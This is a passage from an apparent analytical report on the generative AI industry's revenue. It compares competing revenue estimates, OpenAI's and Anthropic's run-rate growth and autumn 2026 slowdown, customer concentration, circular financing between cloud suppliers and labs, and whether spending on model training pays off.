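Only grades A and B count as audit-grade. The grade A companies mostly sell chips or rent computing power to others in the industry, so little of their revenue remains once Dubach removes the overlaps. The $63.2 billion comes almost entirely from grade B: $26 billion from Microsoft, $15 billion from Amazon's cloud business, $19 billion from Palantir, IBM, Baidu and Alibaba, and $3 billion from smaller AI products. The higher figure of $72.5 billion also includes the margins of server makers and CoreWeave's sales to customers other than Microsoft.

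The name "audit-grade" is too strong for the evidence behind Dubach's $63.2 billion total. Auditors do not check what executives say on earnings calls, and several of the amounts are run rates from early 2026 rather than revenue for 2025. The total also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose accounts were private in May. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, was $67.8 billion, which is more than Dubach's total for all the companies he counted. Dubach expected the total to approach $90 billion to $100 billion if Google Cloud, Meta and a few others started to publish amounts. It is therefore best read as a minimum that can change when companies disclose more, as well as when they sell more.

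Two steps in Dubach's reconciliation are also weak. To get from Gartner's total to IDC's, Dubach needs to remove $1,171 billion, but the listed items add up to only $1,089 billion. Removing all $283 billion of Gartner's services, instead of the $200 billion Dubach lists, would close the gap, but IDC includes services. In the last step, from $63.2 billion to Menlo's $37 billion, Dubach removes foreign sales and older kinds of AI and arrives close to Menlo's figure. But the businesses in Menlo's survey could report what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic directly, and the $63.2 billion excludes those payments. The match is probably mostly a coincidence, though Dubach concedes only that it is partly one.

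### AI revenue inside older products

Each of these totals depends on how it counts products that existed before generative AI. If a software company adds an AI assistant to a $30-a-month office package and raises the price to $33, its monthly AI revenue per customer could be the full $33, because the product now contains AI, or only the $3 increase. It could also be nothing, if the company would have raised the price anyway. Gartner counts phones the first way. The $3 is a better measure of what customers pay for AI, but it leaves out revenue from any customers who would have left for a competitor without the assistant.

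Few software companies report enough to calculate even the $3, and US accounting rules do not require them to report AI as a separate segment. Dubach found $17.5 billion of AI revenue at established software companies, in a market worth more than $400 billion. Salesforce reported $800 million for its AI agents, Workday $400 million for its AI products and Adobe $250 million for its image generator. Dubach can't tell whether AI sales are small or companies include them in the price of ordinary subscriptions.

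Advertising is harder still, because nobody pays for the AI separately. Suppose a social network sells $100 billion of adverts, advertisers use its AI tools to place $40 billion of them, and better targeting increases clicks by 4 percent. The network could say that its AI tools handle $40 billion of sales, but if the price of a click stays the same, the AI has brought in only about $4 billion. A total of direct AI sales would include none of this money. Much of the improvement may also come from older machine learning, which advertising companies used long before ChatGPT, rather than generative AI.

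This affects Meta and Google most. Meta is one of the largest buyers of AI equipment but earns most of its money from adverts. Comparing hyperscalers' total capital spending with sales of AI products therefore includes Meta's costs but almost none of the benefit. Analysts can leave Meta out of both sides, or estimate the extra advertising revenue and add it. Using the $40 billion in the example would make the equipment look about ten times as productive as it is.

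Microsoft's AI run rate of $37 billion, which Dubach used, included about $11 billion that overlapped with OpenAI's business, so adding OpenAI's revenue to Microsoft's without removing the overlap would count that money twice. Companies also report different measures of AI sales. Tunguz (2026) collected statements from around the beginning of 2025, when Microsoft reported a run rate of $13 billion and IBM reported a generative AI "book of business" of more than $5 billion since it began selling such services. About four fifths of IBM's figure was consulting. Accenture reported $1.2 billion of new bookings in one quarter, but only about $500 million of revenue. IBM's cumulative total can't be added to Microsoft's yearly rate, and neither shows what customers paid in a particular quarter.

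Exponential View's estimate excludes China, where AI revenue is hard to measure, while Dubach's and Gartner's cover the whole world. According to IDC (2026), China accounted for $7.8 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, or 8.7 percent of the world total. If its share of revenue were the same, including China would raise Exponential View's $110 billion to about $120 billion. The true share could be quite different, since prices and chip supplies differ in China. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts revenue at each specialised Chinese lab still below $1 billion a year in late 2025. Most of the missing revenue probably belongs to larger companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

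### An "AI GDP" built from electricity use

Some economists have avoided companies' revenue figures altogether. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, estimated an "AI GDP" for the United States. They imagine that all the data centres and AI research stand on a separate island, which buys electricity and labour from the mainland and sells AI services back to it. The island's GDP is the value of what it produces minus what it buys. (The paper gives the authors' views and not the Bank's. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute.)

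They started with estimates of how much electricity AI data centres use, and used the types of chip installed to calculate how many hours the chips had run. They then multiplied those hours by the market price for renting each type of chip, which gave $219.2 billion of computing in 2025. They assumed that half of it went to training and research and half to serving users, and that companies sold the serving half for 1.5 times its cost.

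| Component, US, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training and research computing | $109.6 billion |
| AI services revenue (1.5 × $109.6 billion) | $164.4 billion |
| Minus electricity | $11.9 billion |
| Minus labour | $11.3 billion |
| AI GDP | $250.7 billion |

The $164.4 billion total is about four times what Exponential View's figures imply for the whole world outside China, mostly because of the method. It is what AI services would bring in if every hour of computing earned the assumed markup, whether or not anyone paid. Korinek and McKelvey consider this an advantage because it gives a value to free chatbots, which ordinary revenue figures miss. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together recognised about $17.7 billion of revenue in 2025.

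The method suits economists who want to know how much AI the country produces, but it is of little use for judging whether the spending has paid off, because the calculation starts from the equipment. If a company installed twice as many chips and ran them at the same rate, AI GDP would roughly double even if no customer paid a dollar more. The assumption that computing divides equally between training and serving users is also uncertain because it is based on anecdotal accounts, and the authors describe their information about profit margins as limited.

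Korinek and McKelvey also adjust for quality. They estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94 percent a year, so real AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in 2025, compared with 145 percent in current dollars. Lenders and shareholders need to be repaid in current dollars, so the 145 percent figure is the relevant one for them.

Free use also has value to users. Business Engineer cites Stanford research that asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI tools for a month, and estimated the benefit to US consumers at about $14 billion a month, compared with $11 billion of revenue. Business Engineer subtracts the revenue from the benefit and concludes that $3 billion to $4 billion a month is missing from the accounts. But this benefit, which economists call consumer surplus, is by definition what people gain beyond what they pay, so all $14 billion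 is additional to revenue, and none of it goes to the companies that bought the chips.

### Whether annualised totals flatter the industry

Headlines about the June study could quote either $110 billion or $175 billion, but the industry had not yet received the larger amount. Dubach argues that lenders should therefore rely on recognised revenue, because borrowers repay their debts with cash from actual sales. The objection to using the run rate is stronger for the whole industry than for a single lab, because the industry total includes the rent labs pay for computing power to train models. If investors stopped funding the labs, that part of the run rate could disappear even if customers kept buying as before.

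Azhar replies that Exponential View's past estimates have been too low. Its forecasts for September 2025 and June 2026 both fell short of the revenue it later calculated, mainly because Anthropic grew faster than expected. Newer figures support this. In *Madness and mayhem*, Azhar (2026) put revenue at $188 billion for the twelve months to October and the run rate at $345 billion, 4.2 times its level a year earlier. Four months after the study, the twelve-month total had passed the run rate that critics might have called inflated.

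The October figures are hard to reconcile with the June ones. Azhar calculates growth of about 43 percent a quarter, which would have raised annualised revenue from $175 billion in June to about $280 billion in October, not $345 billion. Faster growth over the summer could explain that difference, but it is not enough to explain the rise in the twelve-month total from $110 billion to $188 billion. For that, the industry must have earned about $101 billion between July and October, whereas steady growth in monthly sales from $14.6 billion in June to $28.8 billion in October would have produced only about $91 billion.

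Exponential View may have raised its estimates for earlier months, or it may now count more kinds of revenue. If it raised the earlier estimates, the June run-rate figure was too low and Azhar's reply is stronger. If it counts more kinds of revenue, part of the increase since June comes from the new definition, not new sales.

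## Revenue growth since 2022, and the few firms and customers behind it

OpenAI had $28 million of revenue in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT. By the end of October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were selling at a rate of about $131 billion a year. Their sales are the longest record of what customers pay for generative AI, and much of the rest of the industry depends on those sales.

Epoch AI has added up the two labs' run rates since the start of 2024. The table continues its series with later figures.

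| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2 billion | $0.09 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026, as first reported | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| End of July 2026, after OpenAI's correction | $30 billion | $65 billion | $95 billion |
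| End of September 2026 | $50 billion | $71 billion | $121 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion |

(OpenAI's first three figures are what remains after subtracting Anthropic's run rate from Epoch AI's total. The last one assumes that OpenAI's run rate in October was the same as in September and November.)

The two labs' combined run rate roughly tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. Epoch AI calculated that it was growing 7.5-fold a year in 2026, and noted that technology companies with more than $1 billion of sales very rarely double them in a year. That calculation used the $40 billion figure for OpenAI, which the company later lowered to $30 billion. With the lower figure, the run rate was growing about 6.4-fold a year, still faster than in 2025.

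The series also combines two accounting methods. Anthropic reports gross revenue, which includes the cloud companies' share of its sales, while OpenAI reports revenue net of that share. Anthropic supplied about 4 percent of the total at the start of 2024 and 59 percent by September 2026, so the total went from almost entirely net to mostly gross. This shift accounts for some of the growth, but far too little to explain a fiftyfold increase.

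Some published growth figures are also easy to misread. IDC's *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026) gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $20 billion. That must be the run rate at the end of the year, because OpenAI recognised only $13.07 billion. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the business had grown "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026. Its recognised revenue grew 2.3-fold that quarter, and its run rate slightly more than threefold. Amodei was almost certainly giving an annual rate, since tripling every quarter gives 81-fold growth in a year.

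### From chatbots to coding agents

Revenue grew in two bursts. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's main product was GPT-3, a text-generating model that developers could build into their own software, and few people had a use for it. ChatGPT and the stronger model GPT-4, which followed in 2023, raised OpenAI's annual revenue run rate to $1 billion that year, more than ten times its earlier level. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024.

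Epoch AI attributes the second burst to coding agents, programs that take a description of a software task, read the existing code, edit it and run tests until it works. It thinks they became good enough for much wider use around the time Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The timing fits Anthropic's sales. Anthropic (2025) reported a run rate of more than $5 billion in August 2025, which grew about 15 percent a month to $9 billion in December. It then grew more than 40 percent a month, to $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in early April.

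Coding agents bring in more money per user than chatbots because they do far more computing for each request. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent reads 2 million tokens (fragments of words) of code and writes 100,000. At the prices that Sacra lists for Opus 5.5, $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, the task costs $10. A programmer who gives the agent 20 such tasks a month spends $200, compared with $20 for a chatbot subscription. The real bill would be lower because Anthropic discounts text that the agent has already read once. Revenue can therefore grow quickly even if the number of users doesn't.

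Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, doesn't account for most of this growth. Its revenue run rate was above $2.5 billion in February, according to Patience, less than a fifth of the company's total. But that figure excludes Anthropic's sales of its models to other companies that make coding tools. No published figure covers all of the labs' revenue from programming, so the case that coding agents caused the growth rests mainly on timing.

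Most of the new revenue came from businesses. The number of customers spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic rose from 500 in February to more than 1,000 in early April, according to Patience. InterCapital puts the business share of Anthropic's revenue at about 85 percent, whereas OpenAI depends mostly on consumers. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

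### The slowdown of autumn 2026

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 percent in the third. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, $5.4 billion in the third quarter compared with $6.8 billion in the second. Price cuts of about $600 million explain less than half of that difference.

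Anthropic's growth picked up again in October, when its run rate rose by $10 billion. OpenAI's growth seems to have stopped at about the same time. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was about 20 percent below its internal expectations, which implies a target of around $62 billion. Axios had already mentioned reports in June that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets.

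The *Journal*'s anonymous sources blame much of the flat revenue on customers' poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. But OpenAI announced that model in November, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so its reception can explain at most one of the two flat months. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) adds that OpenAI's customers had not increased their spending, but this is more a description of the problem than an explanation. Competition probably contributed. Forlini mentions well-received new models from Google and Amazon, as well as Anthropic's strength among businesses.

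OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing", that its advertising business was expanding fast and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. The doubling doesn't contradict the report, because the flat period came after the third quarter ended in September. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Landymore says it adds income from active subscriptions to usage charges projected from recent data, which is similar to Anthropic's method.

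OpenAI's quarterly revenue will probably keep rising for a while even if its run rate doesn't. If the run rate climbed steadily from $28 billion to $50 billion over the third quarter, revenue for that quarter was about $9.5 billion. If it then stayed at $50 billion, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, about 30 percent more, even though monthly sales had stopped growing in September.

The two labs' slowdowns came at different times, as the changes in their run rates show.

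| Change in run rate | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July to end of September | +$20 billion | +$6 billion | +$26 billion |
| October | about zero | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic each gained most when the other's growth was slow or stalled. Together they added $13 billion a month in August and September and $10 billion in October, a much milder slowdown than either company had alone. One likely reason is that customers moved work from one lab to the other. Sacra reports that many companies use both and switch when a new release changes which model is better, and that OpenAI was cutting prices sharply in the summer. The evidence for switching is circumstantial because neither lab publishes how much business it wins from the other.

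The labs' combined run rate grew by 38 percent from July to October, a pace that would multiply it by about 3.6 over a year. That is well below the pace of early 2026 but slightly above that of 2024.

### How much of the industry the two labs make up

Epoch AI compared the two labs' run rate of over $100 billion with an industry total approaching $200 billion, so the labs account for about half of the total. Exponential View's later estimate for October can be used to compare figures from the same month.

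| Basis | OpenAI and Anthropic | Industry run rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each lab reports it | $131 billion | $345 billion | 38% |
| Both gross | $151 billion | $345 billion | 44% |

The second row assumes that OpenAI's gross run rate was still about $70 billion. Using net run rates for both labs would give a share below 38 percent, but Anthropic hasn't published enough to calculate the exact share.

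The two labs' share of customers' own spending must be higher than either percentage, because the industry total includes the rent the labs pay for training. Between a third and a half of the industry's revenue goes through the two labs, but they keep a much smaller part of it after paying the cloud companies.

The other specialised labs are far smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic. France's Mistral, xAI (before SpaceX bought it) and the Chinese labs each had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026, according to Epoch AI. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the large companies behind most of the remaining revenue, such as Google and Microsoft, can keep investing in AI through a bad year because they earn money elsewhere.

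### The labs' own customers

Anthropic relied less on its largest customers in 2026 than in 2025. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, citing Reuters, reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. Some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. According to Sacra, no customer supplied more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together supplied about 25 percent.

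Sacra also reports that customers outside the top five generated 79 percent of revenue in the third quarter. If the same five companies led throughout, their share fell to 21 percent from about 29 percent in the first half of the year. Over the nine months, the top five accounted for a quarter of revenue, or $8.3 billion, an average of nearly $1.7 billion each.

Most of Anthropic's money also comes from a very small fraction of its customers.

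| Customers, twelve months to September 2026 | Number | Revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent $100,000 or more | 11,900 | $26.1 billion (74%) | $2.2 million |
| Spent less | about 40 million | $9.2 billion (26%) | $230 |

In the larger group, more than 1,900 customers spent over $1 million each, and about 250 of them spent over $10 million, according to Rijo. This pattern is normal for a company that sells mostly to businesses, and it means Anthropic's revenue depends on decisions by a few thousand finance departments rather than the habits of 40 million individual users.

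Those businesses have been spending much more each year. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that its customers from a year earlier, including those who had since left, were paying about nine times as much in total. Its third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times that of a year earlier. If both figures compare the same periods, those earlier customers supplied almost three quarters of that revenue and new customers the rest.

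Customers who multiply their spending this quickly can also cut it quickly. Axios described businesses starting to push back against their AI bills in June, just before Anthropic's growth slowed. Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to make revenue more predictable by offering lower prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

A large customer that resells Anthropic's models is in some ways a safer buyer than one that uses them itself. Cursor, which may be one of Anthropic's five largest customers, has thousands of programmers paying for its product, so losing a few of them hardly matters. But Cursor also offers models from OpenAI and Google and can steer its users towards whichever is cheapest. It built one of its own models on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Labs can also lose such customers by competing with them. Spellbook, which sells contract-review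 software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product, according to Sacra.

OpenAI has not published a comparable breakdown. Its larger consumer business probably makes it less dependent on any one buyer, but its sales still stalled in the autumn.

### The order books of the cloud companies

AI labs are the largest customers of some cloud companies. Microsoft has reported more than $600 billion of remaining performance obligations, which is contracted revenue it has not yet recognised. According to IDC, Microsoft's managers said about 45 percent of this came from OpenAI. That is about $270 billion, or more than five years of OpenAI's sales at its current run rate.

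Anthropic has promised a similar amount to three companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Together they equal about 3.4 years of Anthropic's sales at October's run rate. Anthropic must pay them even if it doesn't use the capacity. Dina (2026) takes the title *We must pay Google the difference* from the prospectus's description of such a shortfall.

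The cloud companies receive the money in their backlogs only as they deliver the capacity, which will take years. If customers' spending on AI stopped growing, the backlogs would stay the same until a lab missed a payment or renegotiated its contract.

Smaller suppliers depend even more on a few buyers. In *Customer Concentration, Explained*, Sean (2026) found that in the September quarter the largest customer supplied 30 percent of revenue at CoreWeave and 33 percent at Nebius, another neocloud. The filings identify these customers only by letter. CoreWeave's figure is much lower than the 67 percent that Microsoft supplied in Dubach's earlier count, but spreading sales over more buyers reduces the risk less if several of them rent the chips for the same lab.

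*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared suppliers' largest commitments with their yearly revenue. The commitments were 9.9 times yearly revenue at Oracle and 3,133 times at Nscale, a young neocloud that is building data centres for the labs. Nscale's ratio is so high mainly because the company has hardly any sales yet, but the ratio still means that almost all of the company's expected income depends on contracts it has not begun to fulfil.

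Investors in the labs' suppliers react to news about the labs. Cape Fear Advisors checked seven hardware and cloud companies whose shares fell on 8 October, after the report of OpenAI's lower revenue figure, and found that none had mentioned OpenAI in a filing that day or the next. Shares in CoreWeave, one of the seven, fell another 12 percent on 4 December, after the report of OpenAI's flat run rate. Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent the same day, but OpenAI was not the only cause, because Nvidia's chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

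### Circular financing

Several of these suppliers also own part of the labs that buy from them. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer buys the supplier's products. Microsoft and OpenAI are the best-documented case, because OpenAI's 2025 accounts leaked.

1. Microsoft bought a stake in OpenAI, paying more than $13 billion in total. It recorded the stake as an asset, so the purchase did not reduce its profit. OpenAI received cash but no revenue.
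2. OpenAI used its cash, from Microsoft, other investors and its own customers, to pay its bills. Close to half of its $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors, including about 81 percent of the cost of serving its customers.
3. Microsoft recorded what OpenAI paid for computing as revenue of its cloud business, and recorded what OpenAI had promised to pay later as part of its backlog.

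How much of Microsoft's income from OpenAI in 2025 came from people who use AI? Suppose OpenAI paid Microsoft $16 billion that year. Even if all of OpenAI's revenue had gone to Microsoft, about $3 billion must have come from investors. If customers' money instead covered the same share of every bill, it paid for 38 percent of the $16 billion, and investors paid for about $10 billion. (The estimate is rough, because some of OpenAI's costs, such as shares given to staff, don't use cash.)

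Microsoft had invested a little over $13 billion in OpenAI in total, less than OpenAI paid it in 2025 alone, and OpenAI had many other investors. Most of the investor money that reached Microsoft that year therefore came from those other investors. That is real income for Microsoft, but it isn't evidence that customers want AI.

### When circular financing inflates revenue

If a lab rents $100 of computing from a cloud company to train a model, the cloud company reports $100 in revenue, regardless of where the lab got the money.

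| Source of the lab's $100 | Cloud company's revenue | Change in cloud company's cash | Paid by end customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's customers | $100 | +$100 | $100 |
| Outside investors | $100 | +$100 | $0 |
| The cloud company, in exchange for shares | $100 | $0 | $0 |

(The cash column leaves out the cost of running the data centre.)

In the third case, the cloud company has in effect swapped $100 of computing for $100 of shares. Its revenue is legitimate as long as the shares are worth $100 and the computing sells at a normal price. If the shares are worth only $60, the other $40 is effectively a discount, and the true revenue is $60. Outsiders can rarely check this, because a private company's share price is set by a handful of investors, some of them its suppliers.

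Deduplication only partly solves the problem. Subtracting all the lab's spending on computing gives an industry total of $100 in the first case and zero in the other two, which matches what end customers paid. Subtracting only the computing that serves customers gives $200, $100 and $100, because training counts as a purchase in its own right. Exponential View's total includes rent for training, so it probably contains some circular money. Neither method can distinguish the second case from the third, because both are based on sales, not on who financed the buyer.

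IDC argues that overlapping investments and supply deals among AI companies make reported growth an unreliable measure of demand. Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026 while selling it chips. Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave, which supplies Oracle, which has a $300 billion agreement with OpenAI. IDC considers the revenue real, but nobody outside the companies can separate it from the investment.

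The arrangements also increase suppliers' exposure to a single event. If investors lost confidence in a lab, its supplier would lose sales and part of its backlog, and its stake in the lab would lose value at the same time. Good news about a lab would likewise raise all three. Amazon raised the recorded value of its stake in Anthropic by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites Amazon's quarterly report. Such a gain adds to Amazon's profit but not its revenue, so a comparison of AI sales with spending should leave it out.

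Defenders reply that suppliers have often helped to finance their customers when a new technology needed expensive equipment. IDC accepts this and doesn't dispute that demand for computing is real. A supplier's investment can also cover only part of what the customer has promised to spend. According to InterCapital, Amazon promised in April 2026 to invest another $25 billion in Anthropic, $5 billion of it immediately. Even if Anthropic spent all of this on Amazon's computing, it would cover less than a quarter of the $110 billion Anthropic has promised to pay. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

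Whether customers can supply the money for computing depends on the lab. Anthropic recognised $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, so it could have paid for that computing without any money from its suppliers. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue would not have covered its payments to Microsoft. The criticism of supplier funding therefore applies much more to OpenAI, whose flat sales in the autumn strengthened the case against it. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, though a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

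IDC proposes judging demand by the AI revenue of companies that sell business software, because their customers pay from ordinary budgets and have no stake in the seller. This avoids counting circular money, but Dubach could find only $17.5 billion of such revenue. The labs' own sales to businesses are a larger sample and largely meet the same criteria, since a bank that pays for Claude usually has no investment from Anthropic. However, in IDC's survey of those buyers, few organisations could measure a financial gain from their AI projects, though many reported that individual employees had become more productive.

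## Spending on models, and the labs' losses and profits

Anthropic and OpenAI spend more on developing new models than on running the ones they already sell. A model can earn money for months or years after its training ends, so in economic terms developing one is an investment, like buying a machine. But US accounting rules require companies to record research and development as an expense when they do the work, because the result may not sell.

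Film studios follow a different rule. A studio that spends $100 million on a film records the cost as an asset and deducts it from profit gradually as the film earns money. A lab that spends $100 million on training a model must deduct the whole amount from that year's profit, even if the model doesn't go on sale until the following January.

Totals of capital spending therefore don't count the labs' spending on models. They do count the chips, which appear in the accounts of the cloud company that bought them, but a large part of the labs' money goes elsewhere. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. This included $8.3 billion for research computing, $4.6 billion for staff pay, and about $1 billion for data, including payments to human experts.

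### Judging each model as a separate investment

A lab that trains a more expensive model every year can report growing losses even if every model earns back its cost. Dario Amodei made this argument in August 2025 on the Cheeky Pint podcast, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his example, which uses round numbers. A lab spends $100 million on a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion on its next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. That year the lab spends $10 billion on a third model.

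| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the previous year's model | $0 | $0.2 billion | $2 billion |
| Spending on the next model | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Profit, charging training at once | −$0.1 billion | −$0.8 billion | −$8 billion |
| Profit, charging each model's cost in the year it earns | $0 | $0.1 billion | $1 billion |

The same relationship holds for any lab of this kind. Let C be last year's spending on training, R the amount that each dollar of it earns this year, and g the number of times by which the training budget has grown. Then:

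Reported profit = R × C − g × C = (R − g) × C

In Amodei's example, R is 2 and g is 10, so the lab loses eight times what it spent on training the year before. It reports a loss whenever g is larger than R, however good its models are. If it spent $10 billion again in 2026 instead of raising the budget, it would collect $20 billion from the 2025 model and report a profit of $10 billion.

The example also shows that the lab's finances depend heavily on its latest model. Over the three years, the lab spends $11.1 billion and receives $2.2 billion, so the model it trained in 2025 has to bring in at least $8.9 billion for the lab to break even. If that model fails, the profits on the earlier two will cover little of its cost. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei attributed Anthropic's relatively cautious spending to the risk that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company.

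Amodei's numbers leave out the cost of running the model, though he acknowledged that cost in the interview. If the lab spends 50 cents on computing for every dollar of sales, it keeps only $1 billion of the $2 billion in revenue from its $1 billion model and breaks even. R should therefore measure what is left of revenue after the cost of serving customers.

### What GPT-5 earned and cost

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for each model, so they counted everything the company sold in those four months and called it the "GPT-5 bundle". They estimated the costs from press reports, headcounts and salaries listed in US visa filings.

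| GPT-5 bundle | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to serve users, paying and free | $4 billion |
| Staff pay for running the models | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

After paying for computing, OpenAI kept about $2 billion, or roughly 30 percent of its revenue. After also paying for staff, marketing and administration, it about broke even. Sevilla and colleagues estimate the result at −5 percent of revenue, with a plausible range from −30 to 10 percent. OpenAI didn't earn back the $5 billion it had spent on research before the launch. Even with a margin of 45 percent after computing costs, the top of their range, it would have kept only $2.7 billion.

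The estimates are rough. Sevilla and colleagues raised their figure for computing costs in March 2026, after people familiar with the matter gave them new information. They had to assume that 40 percent of staff pay went to running the models and the rest to research. OpenAI's leaked accounts suggest that the true costs were higher still. If the bundle's overheads stayed at the same share of revenue all year, the estimates account for about $28 billion of costs in 2025. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue adds perhaps $2.6 billion. The accounts show total costs of $34 billion, which leaves more than $3 billion unexplained.

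### Testing the premises

Amodei's argument holds only if each model earns for long enough to cover its development costs. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only four months, partly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Sevilla and colleagues also looked at a longer period, up to early March 2026, that included GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2. By then OpenAI had about $4 billion left after computing costs, but had spent over $7 billion developing the models.

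An older model can keep earning money after a newer one replaces it. According to FutureSearch, a research company, average margins across all models on access sold to developers stayed above 50 percent through 2025. Customers had moved towards cheaper, older models, and more of the sales came from contracts with large businesses. Margins on the newest models were lower, so a four-month window probably understates what a model earns over its life.

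A full year gives older models more time to earn back their research spending, and the figures can be worked out from the same research. OpenAI kept about $4.3 billion of its 2025 revenue after computing costs. If its research spending grew 2.3-fold that year, as its spending on research computing did, it had spent about $6.5 billion in 2024. Each dollar of research in 2024 therefore brought back about 66 cents in 2025, so in the formula above R was 0.66 and g was 2.3. Had research spending not grown, OpenAI would still have been about $2.2 billion short, before paying for marketing and administration. The growth in research spending, about $8.5 billion, explains only about 40 percent of the $21 billion by which costs exceeded revenue that year.

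Deciding which costs belong to a model is also hard. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, probably helped it develop GPT-5, and some of the work on GPT-5 will help with later models. Some experiments led to nothing. Sevilla and colleagues counted only spending after o3's release in April 2025, a choice they regard as conservative. Including another year of earlier spending would make GPT-5 look much worse, while assigning some of the cost to GPT-6 would make it look better. Judging the company's whole research budget over several years avoids this problem but delays the answer.

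The remaining premise is that training budgets grow because the labs choose to expand, and that they could stop. ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* reports that in 2024 Amodei expected the cost of training a model to rise from about $100 million to $1 billion, then to $10 billion and $100 billion. But a lab that stopped would keep its profits only until a rival released something better. Part of each year's training budget is therefore closer to maintenance, like replacing a worn-out machine, than to expansion. No lab has published how much it would have to spend just to keep its customers.

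Sevilla and colleagues still think that the labs could become profitable. If only a few labs remain, customers will have less choice and prices could stay high. Labs can also specialise, as Anthropic has done with programming, or make it harder for customers to leave. OpenAI could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year in advertising revenue without gaining any users.

### Why gross margin depends on the definition

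Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying customers. For a lab, most of that cost is the computing used to answer their requests. Gross margin should show whether selling more would help pay for research, but it can vary greatly with the definition used. The table uses Sevilla and colleagues' data for OpenAI in 2025, when revenue was $13.1 billion.

| Counted as the cost of supplying customers | Cost | Gross margin |
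|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying users | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Computing for all users | $8.8 billion | 33% |
| Computing for all users, and Microsoft's share of revenue | $11.4 billion | 13% |

Counting the computing for free users as a marketing expense doubles the margin, but OpenAI still has to pay for it. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue is about 20 percent, though neither company has confirmed the rate. Sevilla and colleagues leave this share out because it comes from one company's deal and doesn't affect what it costs to run a model. An estimate of how much cash OpenAI has left should include it.

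Published margins for OpenAI vary just as widely, and sources differ on whether the margin rose or fell between 2024 and 2025. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports a fall from 40 percent to 33 percent, as the cost of running the models quadrupled. Zitron's newsletter article *Why everybody is losing money on AI* gives 10 percent for 2024 and a leaked figure of 48 percent for 2025. Zitron also says that OpenAI would have lost $2.2 billion in 2024 even without the cost of training. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it broke even that year before research costs, but they leave out staff pay in shares.

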